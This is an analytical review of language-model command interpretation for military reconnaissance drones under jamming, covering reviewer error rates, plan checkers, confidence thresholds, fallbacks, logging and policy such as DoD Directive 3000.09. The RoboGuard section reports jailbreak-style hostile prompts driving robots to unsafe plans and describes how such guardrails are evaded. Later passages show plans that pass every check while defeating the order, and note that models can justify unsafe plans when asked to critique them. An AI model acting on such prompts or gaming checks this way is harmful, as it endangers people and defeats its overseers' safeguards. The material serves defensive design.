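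The model must label the intent "unknown" if it is unclear. Otherwise, the intent must be one of 13: inspect, survey, suspend, abort, status, go to, land, zoom, video on, video off, altitude, return to launch, and battery. The target must be one of five drones, one of three teams, or all drones.

The software executes a command if the confidence reaches the higher of two thresholds. Between the two, it asks the operator to confirm, and below the lower one it asks for the command again. It rejects commands that make no sense in the drone's current state, such as landing when already on the ground. It asks the operator to confirm critical commands such as "abort" even when the confidence reaches the higher threshold.

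Speech recognition often confuses words that sound alike, such as "two" and "too" or "red" and "read". It once transcribed "Drone four, zoom" as "Drone person". Ameri and colleagues therefore tested a version in which the model looks for drone vocabulary that sounds like the transcript. The model must lower its confidence by at least 0.1 whenever it corrects a word.

The test ran for 10,000 iterations, with synthetic speech in 14 voices and 11 accents. To imitate tired operators and bad audio, the researchers left the target out of 15% of commands and turned 5% of harmless commands into critical ones.

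| Audio | Phonetic correction | Intent right | Target right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No | 84.8% | 57.4% | 50.6% |
| Clean | Yes | 91.5% | 75.4% | 70.5% |
| Noisy | No | 76.0% | 51.3% | 42.5% |
| Noisy | Yes | 84.6% | 70.4% | 62.9% |

The model was less accurate at identifying which drone should act than what it should do. An operator with a single drone doesn't need to name a target, so the intent scores are the better guide for the patrol flight. Accuracy was by far the worst for the command "zoom" and nearly perfect for "altitude", even in noise, so a designer could gain some accuracy by choosing longer, more distinctive words.

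Correction helped every accent, and in noise it helped Jamaican English most, by 15.8 points. Some of the synthetic speech was hard for people to understand, so results might be better with real voices, though perhaps not with stressed operators. In *IVG-UAV* (2026), a voice-guided fruit-picking drone interpreted seven of ten spoken commands correctly, and unclear pronunciation caused two of the three failures.

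A closed list of intents makes a misreading easy to describe and check, but it can't express the purpose behind an order. "Go to the quarry" fits the list well, but "Do nothing that would give away its position" has no matching intent and should be classified as "unknown". The list suits short changes to a tasking that somebody has already reviewed in full.

### Wrong commands or constant questions

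Ameri and colleagues also measured how often the system executed a critical command in error. Phonetic correction cut this rate from 32.0% to 7.4% in clean audio and from 41.4% to 15.3% in noise. They wanted this rate to be close to zero at any noise level. Without correction, the rate of wrongly executed non-critical commands was 13.4% in clean audio and 22.2% in noise.

A higher threshold for execution would stop more of these errors but produce more questions. Of 100 commands in clean audio with correction, the model gets about 70 completely right. Executing all 100 would therefore cause about 30 wrong actions, while confirming each one would take 100 questions. If the model's confidence were low on exactly the commands it got wrong, about 30 questions would be enough. Whether a real system comes close to that depends on how well its confidence predicts its errors.

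A designer can find out by testing many thresholds and plotting wrong executions against requests for confirmation. Ameri and colleagues give one result for each condition, so their figures don't show the whole curve. They warn that a system which almost never acts wrongly but keeps prompting the operator would be unusable. Because of the 0.1 penalty, speakers whose words need the most correcting will probably have to confirm the most commands.

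The test had no human operators to answer questions, so the failure rates above probably describe the system's performance before an operator responds. Because critical commands always need confirmation, an attentive operator should stop most false aborts.

Even when the words were recognised perfectly, the model confused "abort" with "suspend". An aborted drone returns or lands, and a suspended one hovers, but an operator who shouts "halt" could mean either. For the patrol drone, hovering is the worse mistake because it could leave a noisy aircraft above people in hiding. A list of critical commands built around "abort" and "land" would miss this risk. The limits in the order should determine which commands need confirmation.

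### What server-based planning needed in the field

Voice commands and new taskings both need a working link, and keeping one up takes a lot of work even without a jammer. Ravichandran, Cladera and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania found this in outdoor tests of SPINE, the planner later used to demonstrate PRISM, with GPT-4o running on a remote server (*Deploying Foundation Model-Enabled Air and Ground Robots in the Field*, 2025). The robots carried mesh radios, which pass messages from one to the next, and the team placed extra radios as relays to extend the range. A 5G or satellite connection linked the site to the server.

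All of this took time to set up, because the team had to carry relays to well-chosen places and give the robots frequencies that didn't overlap. For the patrol flight, the best place for a relay might be the far bank of the river, near where six soldiers have just gone missing. An enemy could also locate the relay by its transmissions.

The ground robots completed 12 of 14 missions. Both failures were among the three missions of the longest type, which averaged about 1.2 kilometres. Lost communication and drift in the robot's estimate of its own position caused the failures. In two of the 11 shorter missions, a person had to take over briefly after the robot failed to detect an obstacle. Fourteen missions are too few for a reliable failure rate, but they show that range alone can cut a robot off from its planner.

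Ravichandran, Cladera and colleagues conclude that robots will eventually leave radio range, and that their software should keep working without contact and bring them back into range. This matches the branch that lets the patrol drone keep searching during an outage and then fly home.

The team also flew a drone with a distilled 3-billion-parameter model on board, which completed three of four missions at the first attempt. In the other, the user asked about construction in the northern car park, but the planner confused it with the southern one. The researchers point out that a follow-up command would easily fix this, but nobody could send one during an outage. A back-brief before take-off would have shown that the planner had chosen the southern car park.

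Another observation supports sending pictures to a large model when the link allows. A model with 70 billion parameters, prompted to look for injured people, described blood on someone's clothes and classified the person as injured. A model with 7 billion parameters also described the blood but classified the person as uninjured. The patrol's commander asked whether anyone was hurt, and it is safer to make that judgement at the ground station.

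### How often people catch a wrong plan

The procedure assumes that the reviewer notices mistakes. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) measured how well people do this in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, using a task fairly close to a ground station's. They asked 131 students to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. Software recommended one and was right 75% of the time. The students had 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or pick the other vehicle.

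They accepted 27–28% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 9–15% of the right ones. Combining these rates, they made the right choice about 82% of the time with a brief explanation of the recommendation and about 86% with a full one. They had scored 82–84% in earlier practice rounds without recommendations. The software saved them about three seconds per decision but improved their choices very little, and with more practice they might have done just as well alone.

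A "highly confident" label made people worse at catching the software's errors. They rejected 64% of wrong recommendations with that label, compared with 74% of those marked "somewhat confident". Trusting the "highly confident" label more was reasonable, since 90% of the recommendations that carried it were right. But a reviewer's job is to catch the other 10%, so a designer has reason to leave such labels off a back-brief.

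Better models may not solve this problem. Tatasciore and colleagues cite earlier work in which people rejected wrong advice less often when they knew the software was highly reliable. The share of orders that reach the drone as wrong taskings is the model's error rate multiplied by the reviewer's miss rate. If the model misreads 10% of orders and the reviewer misses 27% of the misreadings, 2.7% of orders get through wrong. Cutting the model's error rate to 2% would reduce that to about 0.5%, but only if the reviewer stayed equally alert.

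In another experiment, reported in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), people noticed some errors but still followed wrong advice about a manoeuvre 56.6% of the time, compared with 75.3% for correct advice.

Showing more of the software's reasoning has mixed effects. In the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, it led people to accept more of the right plans without rejecting more of the wrong ones. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, it made no significant difference to how often people followed wrong advice. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of earlier research, includes work in which it helped people both accept right plans and reject wrong ones. A back-brief should therefore probably show the reading and its consequences, and leave the full reasoning for reviewers who ask.

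Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, found that people used advice less accurately when their decision time in a similar vehicle task was cut from 25 to 12 seconds. Fuller explanations did not make up for the lost time. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, describe the result as people getting worse at detecting the software's errors.

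The evidence from face matching is weaker. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, wrong advice lowered people's accuracy by 44.4% under high time pressure and 31.1% under low time pressure. The difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant, and the software made only two errors in each.

Salatino and colleagues also tested 36 military cadets and officers in a simulated drone task, giving them either 15 or 4 seconds for each decision. On a scale from −100 to 100, their sense of responsibility averaged 75 when they decided alone and 69 when an AI advised them. It was also slightly lower when they had only 4 seconds. Both differences are small, but a reviewer who feels less responsible may check less carefully.

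### Plans that sound right

In the vehicle experiments, people could work out the right answer from numbers on a screen. A back-brief is harder to check because the reviewer has to imagine what the tasking would allow. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this skill at MIT Lincoln Laboratory by giving 62 people rules for a robot playing capture the flag and asking whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. People chose from three possible answers and were right 45% of the time on average.

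Participants tended to approve the rules, so they were usually right when the rules were sound and wrong more often than not when the rules left room for a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped checking once they found it. Participants preferred the formulas translated into English, but the translation didn't raise their scores. Those who knew formal logic did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong.

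The patrol's reviewer could easily do the same. A tasking that forbids circling above people still permits four straight passes overhead, so a reviewer who pictures only one pass may think it is safe. Siu and colleagues recommend testing displays that show example plans alongside the rules. For a drone, planning software could search for the worst flight that the tasking permits, such as the one that spends the longest near people, and draw it on the map.

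Fluent writing can hide errors too. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), some people didn't notice that their language-model assistant had chosen an itinerary that broke the task's requirements. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident but missed hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a specific fault.

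Asking the checker specific questions might help. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review AI plans for writing tasks, some with planted errors. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another answered "what if" questions about changing a step, a third answered both kinds, and a fourth got no questions. The assumptions group accepted the fewest flawed plans, but only its difference from the "what if" group was statistically significant. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, answering the assumption questions was associated with less accurate feedback than getting no questions.

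That is weak support, but asking such a question before launch takes little effort. In the patrol's case, the question would be, "The plan assumes that the order protects the drone's position. Is that right?" That is hard to answer without noticing the mistake. A unit could also test its own reviewers by slipping wrong taskings into training exercises and counting how many they catch.

Commanders may do better than the people in these experiments, since they know what they meant and have more at stake. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, people checked the software's advice more often and rejected more of its errors when a wrong decision would have worse consequences for them. But none of these experiments had commanders reviewing a model's interpretation of their own orders, so it is only a starting assumption that they would catch about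 73% of its errors.

### What review can't fix before launch

*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that operator review greatly improved the success rate in a simulated search and rescue mission. A system built on Qwen-14B-Chat planned flights for three drones, showed the operator a summary and the code, and revised the plan if the operator objected. Ten operators each flew ten scenarios with each of four methods. Missions succeeded 94% of the time with this feedback and 62% without it. When operators wrote the code themselves, they succeeded 87% of the time, but their missions took almost three times as long.

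Without feedback, 12% of missions failed because a relay drone was poorly positioned and 7% because of pathfinding errors. A careful reviewer could catch both kinds of error before launch. The remaining failures, 19% of missions, happened because a drone flew into dangerous wind that appeared more than a minute after the start.

No reviewer could have seen that wind in the original plan. Ji and colleagues give the example of an operator who receives a weather alert and tells the system to avoid the northwest quadrant, which requires a link after launch. If jamming had cut the operators off at take-off, even a perfect review would have raised the success rate only to 81%, unless a branch had covered the wind. A review before launch therefore could not have prevented about half the failures that feedback could.

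### How an approved interpretation goes stale

A reviewer approves a tasking based on what they know at the time. The patrol's tasking may depend on six people being together and still near the quarry, and on the recovery team coming from the south. If one of these changes during an outage, the tasking becomes stale, meaning it was right when the reviewer approved it but no longer serves the order. It can still pass every check by a plan checker, since the rules haven't changed.

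A crude estimate treats the facts as independent and equally likely to change in any minute:

- Chance that the tasking still fits = e^(−n × t ÷ T).

Here n is the number of facts the tasking depends on, t is the time since the last contact, and T is the average time before any one of them changes. With three facts that each change about once an hour, the chance is 61% after 10 minutes and 37% after 20. Real facts don't change this evenly, but the formula shows that halving the number of facts raises the chance as much as halving the outage. A tasking to find "people on foot" stays valid through more changes than one to find six people, but it produces more false finds.

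The drone can see some changes, such as the patrol moving or the light failing, and a branch in the tasking can handle them. It cannot learn that the recovery team now plans to come from the north. Staff can give facts like the team's planned approach an expiry time in the tasking, after which the drone stops relying on them. It might then photograph routes on both sides of the wood instead of only the southern one.

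A new tasking can be out of date by the time it arrives. Suppose the staff approve a search of the farm west of the quarry at minute 14, and the radio keeps trying to send it until the link returns at minute 30. By then the drone has just enough time to get home, and obeying would strand it north of the river after dark. Every tasking should therefore include the time after which the drone must discard it and the battery level and position it assumes.

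When contact returns, the drone should report what it has done and seen before it accepts anything new. On a longer flight, the link might come back for only a minute or two between outages, and the reviewer would have to read the report and approve a tasking in a hurry, when people are most likely to miss an error. The ground station can show only what has changed since the last approval. It can also keep the old tasking in place if the reviewer runs out of time, unless something in the report makes that tasking harmful.

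## What replaces human review when the vehicle interprets alone

A person who reviews a tasking catches misreadings, such as the model taking "its position" to mean the drone's own. The reviewer also adds context the model lacks, such as a report that only five soldiers are still missing, and answers for the decision if it turns out badly. When an on-board model reinterprets the order during an outage, nobody can do any of this, so designers have to rely on limits set before launch, automatic checks and records.

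The experiments on reviewers mostly measured how well people catch errors. The students tested by Tatasciore and colleagues caught about 73% of wrong recommendations, but software that caught as many would add no context and could not be held accountable. Context can matter as much as catching errors. In the simulated rescue missions of Ji and colleagues, half the failures that occurred without operator feedback were due to wind that appeared after launch.

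| Substitute | Catches misreadings | Adds context | Takes responsibility | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved bounds | Only those that cross a limit | Only what staff knew at launch | A person accepts it in advance, which critics dispute | Often not until the drone lands |
| Plan checker | Only those that break a stated rule | No | No | A harmful plan passes without an alarm |
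| Confidence threshold | Only those the model is unsure of | No | No | A wrong plan gets a high score |
| Fallback behaviour | No, but it limits the damage | No | A person chose it in advance | The drone comes home early with little to report |
| Log | Yes, after the flight | Only for later flights | No, but it shows who decided what | Records are missing, often from the worst flights |

The drone needs a message to register that a soldier has reached a checkpoint. None of the five can substitute for that message, so a designer should assume that the drone will get no new context from the ground during an outage.

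### Approved bounds

Approved bounds work by shrinking the set of things the vehicle can do wrong, because ordinary software enforces them whatever the language model proposes. The patrol drone might carry these:

| Kind of limit | Bound for the patrol flight |
|---|---|
| Place | Stay inside the search box except on the way out and home |
| Time | Be back across the river by minute 30 |
| Action | Photograph, mark a place or change the search pattern, but never hover over people or circle above them |
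| Risk | Spend no more than four minutes in total within 500 metres of the same people |

The last bound limits total time, so it can prevent repeated passes that limits on single actions would allow because each pass is harmless by itself. At 10 metres per second, flying straight over the people and out of the 500-metre zone takes 100 seconds. A second pass 300 metres to the side takes another 80. That leaves one minute, so the drone can't make a third pass.

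*VASO* (2026) writes a drone's limits, including altitude and speed, as rules that software can check. Some rules apply to every plan and others only to a particular skill. The researchers scored the general rules on all 400 test plans, but each skill's own rules only on the 40 plans for that skill. The patrol's height ceiling would be a general rule. A minimum distance for photographs would apply to only one skill, so a test of the same size would check it on far fewer plans.

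Bounds don't catch a misreading that stays inside them. If the on-board model decides that the five people are strangers and flies on, it breaks no limit, and the staff find out when they see the pictures. Bounds that are too tight fail more visibly, because the software keeps blocking the model's proposals and the drone keeps falling back. A minimum distance of 300 metres protects the patrol but may make it impossible to see whether anyone is hurt. The staff have to choose the distance before launch, without knowing what the drone will find.

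### How a plan checker writes rules for a scene

The simplest plan checkers compare a waypoint with a boundary on a map. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more ambitious one, RoboGuard, which works out exact rules from general ones that designers write in plain words. The tests used three general rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.

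During the mission, a language model separate from the planner reads these rules, a list of the robot's possible actions and a map of the regions and objects found so far. It turns each general rule into exact rules for that scene, written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen. One rule for the patrol drone might be:

- G ¬go_to(wood)

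G means "at every moment" and ¬ means "not", so the drone must never go to the wood. Conventional software combines all the rules into an automaton, a diagram of permitted and forbidden states, and checks the proposed plan against it one action at a time. If the plan ends in a permitted state, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the software rejects the plan and keeps the robot within the safety rules.

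RoboGuard updates its rules as the map changes. In one test, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard had no rule about them and the robot was free to explore. Once the robot found a person, RoboGuard added a rule that stopped the robot from driving into them.

The researchers tested RoboGuard on seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit, each worded in ten ways. They tried every wording in three simulated settings, which gave 210 trials for each kind of prompt. They then ran 35 harmful requests on a real wheeled robot.

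| Test | Unsafe plans carried out without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans carried out with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests, simulated | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Hostile prompts, simulated | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Hostile prompts, real robot | 100% | 0% |

The robot completed all of its safe tasks with RoboGuard running, so the protection didn't come from blocking everything. When the people writing hostile prompts had full access to RoboGuard's internal state, 5.2% of unsafe plans got through. The real robot had no failures in 35 trials, but that is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%.

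### What these results mean for a drone

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the second stage always enforces the rules it receives. The proof doesn't cover whether those rules are right, and the failures came from wrong or missing rules. Sometimes the language model wrote no rule because it had missed a subtle point, such as that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. If the patrol drone's object detector doesn't detect the people under the trees, the rules won't protect them.

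The language model that writes the rules never receives the user's instructions, which protects it from hostile prompts. On the patrol flight, this would also keep the commander's order from it. It would have no information that this patrol must stay hidden unless the staff added "do not reveal the position of people on the ground" to the general rules before launch.

The tests used GPT-4o, which doesn't run on a drone. Each check took one query of about 4,330 tokens. With Llama 3.1 8B, storing that much context would take almost 0.6 GB of memory on top of the weights. The checker's model also needs time to reason step by step. When it wrote rules without doing so, the share of unsafe plans that got through in the office-building tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. The researchers suggest distilling a small model for this job, which would need its own tests.

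A plan can be unsafe even when each action in it is harmless. Given "go to the east side of the wood, then photograph it", the route planner might connect the two actions with a straight line over the patrol. *GARV* (2026) checks every route a plan allows and returns either a certificate or an example of a route that breaks a rule. If the robot can be held to a chosen route, it also looks for the most efficient safe version of the plan. The certificate is only as reliable as the map and the description of the robot's actions.

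*Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2026) describes a filter that rejects missions a drone cannot physically complete. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 translated a mission into formal logic, and the filter calculated whether the drone could complete it. The filter found an infeasible mission, which exposed a mistake in a language model's translation. On the patrol flight, a similar filter could reject a second look that left too little time to get home. But it would catch a misreading only if the drone could not fly the misread mission. The drone could keep its own position hidden, so the filter would not catch that misreading of the patrol order.

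Model checking, which examines every state a plan could lead to, also becomes impractical for long plans with large vocabularies, according to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026). Ten yes-or-no facts about a scene give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. A drone's designers can keep the check fast by limiting the model to a short list of actions and having it plan only a few steps at a time.

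### A plan that passes every check

Suppose that at minute 20 the on-board model proposes to descend to 40 metres, fly once straight over the five people, photograph them, then climb and resume the search.

| Rule | What the plan does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stay inside the search box | The wood is inside it | Pass |
| Fly between 30 and 120 metres | The lowest point is 40 metres | Pass |
| Never hover over people or circle above them | It makes one straight pass | Pass |
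| Spend at most four minutes within 500 metres of them | The total reaches about 3 minutes 20 seconds | Pass |
| Be back across the river by minute 30 | The detour takes about two minutes | Pass |

Anyone watching from the next hill can see a drone descend towards a wood and learn where to look. This defeats the purpose of the order, but the checker doesn't flag the plan because it breaks no rules.

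The staff could add a rule to stay at least 300 metres from people. The model might then fly a ring of straight legs around the wood at 520 metres, where neither the new rule nor the time limit applies, and an observer would still see that the drone was watching something inside the ring. Each new rule mainly prevents a repeat of the last mistake. A conventional checker can't enforce "Don't reveal the patrol", because whether an action reveals the patrol depends on who is watching and what they would conclude.

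A second language model could compare the plan with the order. AutoTAMP, a planning system described in *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), uses a language model to check whether the planned path matches the instruction. In one study covered by *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, language models used as critics caught up to 90% of the faults they were looking for, and up to 100% of their objections were valid. But the survey also notes that a model that writes unsafe plans can justify them when asked to criticise its own work.

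The critic should therefore be a different model, ideally from a different family. Two models the size of LFM2 2.6B would together need about 4.4 GB, which might just fit on an 8 GB computer alongside the navigation software. The critic still has to interpret the order, so it can make the same kind of mistake as the planner. Designers should test it with the same paired orders and count how often both models fail together.

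### Confidence thresholds with nobody to ask

With a confidence threshold, the vehicle acts on an interpretation only if the model's confidence is high enough. The right level depends on what is at stake. Let p be the chance that the plan is right, G the gain over the fallback behaviour if it is, and L the loss compared with the fallback if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, which gives:

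- Act if p > L ÷ (L + G).

If the staff think revealing the patrol would be nine times as bad as getting a clear picture would be good, the drone should act only when it is more than 90% confident. Taking a photograph from a distance risks much less, so its threshold can be lower. If every action had the same threshold, the drone would take either too many dangerous actions or too few safe ones.

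At a ground station, an uncertain model can prompt the operator for confirmation, as the voice-command system built by Ameri and colleagues does. During an outage, an on-board model can't reach the operator, so it must either act or fall back whenever it is uncertain.

Suppose a model interprets 100 situations and gets 80 right. At a confidence threshold of 90%, it acts on 60 of them, and 57 of those interpretations are right. With a working link, the drone would ask an operator about the other 40. In an outage, it resorts to its fallback behavior in all 40, including 23 where the model's interpretation was correct. The threshold cuts wrong actions from 20 to 3, which may well justify abandoning those 23 correct interpretations.

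All this assumes that the confidence figure is accurate. A designer has to check, using orders like those the drone will receive, that plans scored around 90% are right about nine times in ten. The designer must run this check on the drone's own computer, since probabilities can shift when a model moves between machines.

A model that writes text may not give a usable probability. An alternative is to have it interpret the order several times and count how often the results agree. SELP, another system in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, samples several formal translations of an instruction and takes a vote. If a model makes unrelated mistakes 20% of the time, a majority of three readings is wrong only about 10% of the time. But if a badly worded order causes the same misreading 70% of the time, voting raises the error rate to 78%, and the readings agree often enough to make the wrong interpretation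 look confident.

Outdated information causes a similar problem. A drone still searching for six soldiers may classify a group of five as somebody else with high confidence, and neither voting nor careful calibration would reveal that the number is old.

### Choosing a fallback for each situation

Fallback behaviour takes over when the other safeguards leave the vehicle without an acceptable plan. SOTER, one of the systems that *GARV* discusses, uses a monitor to switch from an unverified high-performance controller to a simpler one with verified safety. A drone can use the same design, with its language model in place of the unverified controller. It should also switch to the fallback when the model crashes, runs out of time or keeps proposing plans that the checker rejects.

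The number of attempts needs a limit, because a model that keeps trying may by chance produce a plan that passes the checker without being any better. In the critic study, 96.5% of the sequences of revised plans settled within three rounds, so three attempts would be a sensible starting point for a drone.

A fallback doesn't interpret the order, so it can't correct a misreading. Its value depends on whether it is safe where the vehicle is, and the usual presets are risky for the patrol drone. Holding position near the wood draws attention to it. Returning at once gives up the rest of the search, and landing could let the enemy capture the drone. Continuing the last approved task is probably the best preset, provided the remaining search lines don't cross the wood again.

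The staff could define a better instruction, such as "move 500 metres away along the current heading, then resume the search without crossing that area". This needs no language model and protects the people whether or not they are the patrol.

When fallback goes wrong, the flight can look uneventful. A drone that rejected three good plans and one that found nobody both return without a useful picture. Staff could tell which had happened only from a record of why the fallback began.

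### A log for review afterwards

A log lets a person do after the flight some of the checking that nobody could do during it. For every reinterpretation, it should contain:

- the order and bounds in force, and the age of each fact from the ground
- the picture or sensor readings that prompted the decision
- the versions of the model and its software
- every proposed tasking, with its confidence and the checker's verdict
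- what the drone then did, from its flight records

The record can also include the model's explanation of its choice, but reviewers should judge the decision mainly by the inputs and the flight path. The record needs little storage, since a hundred photographs of 821 kilobytes each take up 82 megabytes and the text takes far less. When the link returns, even a very slow connection can carry a short summary, so the staff can start checking before the drone lands.

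Investigators can also replay a decision from the log if the drone's computer always gives the same answer to the same input, as each machine did in the small rerun by Michelson and colleagues. They could feed it the same picture with "five soldiers" instead of "six" and see whether the tasking changes. This would show whether stale information or a misread order caused a mistake.

A log can improve later flights. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a critic that reviews completed runs, turns bad behaviour into new rules for the planner and removes rules that trigger too often. On a military drone, a person would need to approve each removal, since a rule against flying near people might trigger constantly in a crowded area and still be working as intended.

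The flights that most need review are the least likely to leave a log, because the records are lost if the drone crashes or the enemy captures it. Captured records may also reveal where the patrol is hiding if the enemy can read them. Encryption reduces that risk, and a short summary sent whenever the link briefly works would give the staff a partial record. Even if a complete log shows that an officer approved the bounds and the model chose the low pass, people still have to decide who should be held responsible for the result.

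### Is approving bounds the same as judging the act?

Hepworth and colleagues argue that the commander still answers for the vehicle's actions during an outage. In what they call meaningful human command, the commander delegates authority by stating an intent and setting bounds, and the machine acts within them. They reject the idea that autonomy leaves a gap in responsibility, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the vehicle's deployment. They also argue on practical grounds that a standard requiring people to be able to intervene depends on a link that an enemy can jam.

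The rival standard is meaningful human control. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, 42 states called for it in a joint statement at UN talks in September 2025. The term has no agreed definition, but Hepworth and colleagues report that existing definitions tend to share four elements: the operator understands the system and its situation, has the means and enough time to intervene, uses a predictable, well-tested system, and works within a framework that assigns accountability. An outage removes the operator's means of intervening, however good the bounds are.

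From this standpoint, approving bounds in advance is different from judging a particular act. The officer who signed the patrol drone's bounds agreed to second looks in general, but never saw five people under trees and couldn't weigh the failing light or the chance that an enemy was watching. The officer decided only how far to trust the model to make that judgement.

Supporters of delegation can reply that armies already accept weapons without continuous human oversight. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, points out that even conventional weapons don't have it once in use, and places human judgement in the decision to authorise force before a weapon is deployed. That is fair for a missile whose operator has already chosen the target. It is less convincing when the vehicle has to work out what the order requires, because the person launching it doesn't yet know what they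 are authorising.

The comparison with human subordinates also has limits, and Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge some of them in their case for meaningful human command. They assess whether machines can meet the principles of mission command, the practice of giving subordinates an intent and leaving the method to them. They rate risk acceptance and competence as applicable to machines. Commander's intent, orders and disciplined initiative get "yes and no", and mutual trust gets "no". A commander can have confidence in a machine's behaviour, but the machine can't share experience or belief with the commander, which is much of why commanders trust subordinates who are out of contact.

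They also describe the scholar Kate Devitt's earlier version of meaningful human command, which borrows from advance care directives, the documents in which patients set out their wishes about future medical treatment. The comparison supports both sides, since people do make binding decisions this way, but a directive can still fit badly when the situation differs from the one its writer imagined.

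The two sides are partly answering different questions. Hepworth and colleagues make a good case for holding the commander accountable, since the commander chose to launch the drone and could have refused. But nobody judged this particular act, as their critics point out, and holding the commander accountable doesn't make the drone's choice any better informed.

How much this matters depends on how wide the bounds are. If the drone may choose only among three actions that an officer has examined, the officer has judged nearly everything except when to act, but if it may do anything inside a search box for 20 minutes, the officer has judged very little. A commander also needs test results to accept the risk knowingly, because someone who has seen only the bounds has to guess how often the model interprets orders correctly. A commander who knows that it got 80 of 100 paired orders right can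 decide whether that is good enough for this patrol.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires when the link fails

The main U.S. policy in this area is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only targets an operator has selected. It explicitly excludes unarmed platforms, so it doesn't apply to the patrol drone.

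The 2023 text has no separate rule for lost communications. Its nearest requirement applies to both kinds of weapon, whether or not the link works. A weapon must complete its engagement within a time, an area and other limits that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". No operator input can arrive during an outage, so a weapon must stop if it can't stay within those limits. Otherwise, it may continue despite losing the link.

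The directive also lists degraded communications and jamming as possible causes of failure, and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites this list as evidence that the directive itself recognises the risks of autonomous weapons.

The original version, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) dates to November 2012, was more specific. In it, the Department of Defense required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised person had not already selected. The 2023 version dropped this clause but kept much of its effect through its definitions. A weapon designed to choose new targets during an outage now counts as autonomous. Senior officials must approve it before development and again before fielding,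 unless it falls under an exemption, such as the one for certain defences against incoming attacks.

That approval may not cover a different language model. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new review if its algorithms change so much that it falls outside what the officials approved. Teams that expect to replace an on-board model every few months would have to work out which replacements require a new review.

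The text may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* gives the signing date as June 5, which put the deadline in early September. The January 2023 version still appears to be the latest public text, so anyone designing an armed system should check for a newer one. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need updating because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

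The department's position on responsibility is close to that of Hepworth and colleagues. An official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of any AI tool. A Senate defence bill would go further by requiring the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, which would be hard to do without good logs.

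International rules are at an earlier stage. Governments meeting in Geneva in November 2026 agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons but did not decide whether the rules would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat.

The directive doesn't cover unarmed drones, but an unarmed drone can still get people killed by leading an enemy to them. Its designers could adopt two of the directive's requirements with little effort: the people responsible for the technology must be able to audit it, and a vehicle that can't stay within its commander's intentions must stop what it is doing or ask. If the patrol drone stops its task, it has to leave the wood quietly rather than hover beside it.

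## Dividing the work and choosing a design

A designer can split the interpretation between the ground and the drone. A large model and a person can interpret the order before launch, and a small model on the drone can handle whatever comes up during the jamming. Researchers have proposed several ways to divide the work and tested some of them. However, none of the studies below used a language model with the link down, although some worked through real outages without one.

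### A small model drafts and a large one checks

*Agentic AI Meets Edge Computing in Autonomous UAV Swarms* (Nguyen, Truong and Le, 2026) describes a design in which a small model on each drone drafts a decision and a larger model at the ground station checks it and corrects it if necessary. As in speculative decoding, checking a draft is quicker than writing one. The messages are also small, since a 200-token tasking is about 800 bytes and takes less than three seconds to send over a 2.4 kbit/s link. To save bandwidth, the drone can upload only low-confidence drafts.

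Sending only the uncertain drafts to the larger model is risky, because a confident misreading would never reach it. Also sending a random sample of the confident drafts would at least show how often this happens. The larger model also depends on the drone's description of the scene. It can flag a low pass over "five people under trees", but it has no reason to if the drone misreports them as "five cows".

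The designer also has to decide what the drone does while it waits for the check. If the draft marks a place on the map, the drone can act on it at once, because the mark is easy to undo. A draft that orders a low pass should wait, because the drone can't undo the pass. In an outage the check never arrives, and the drone has only a small model's unreviewed draft.

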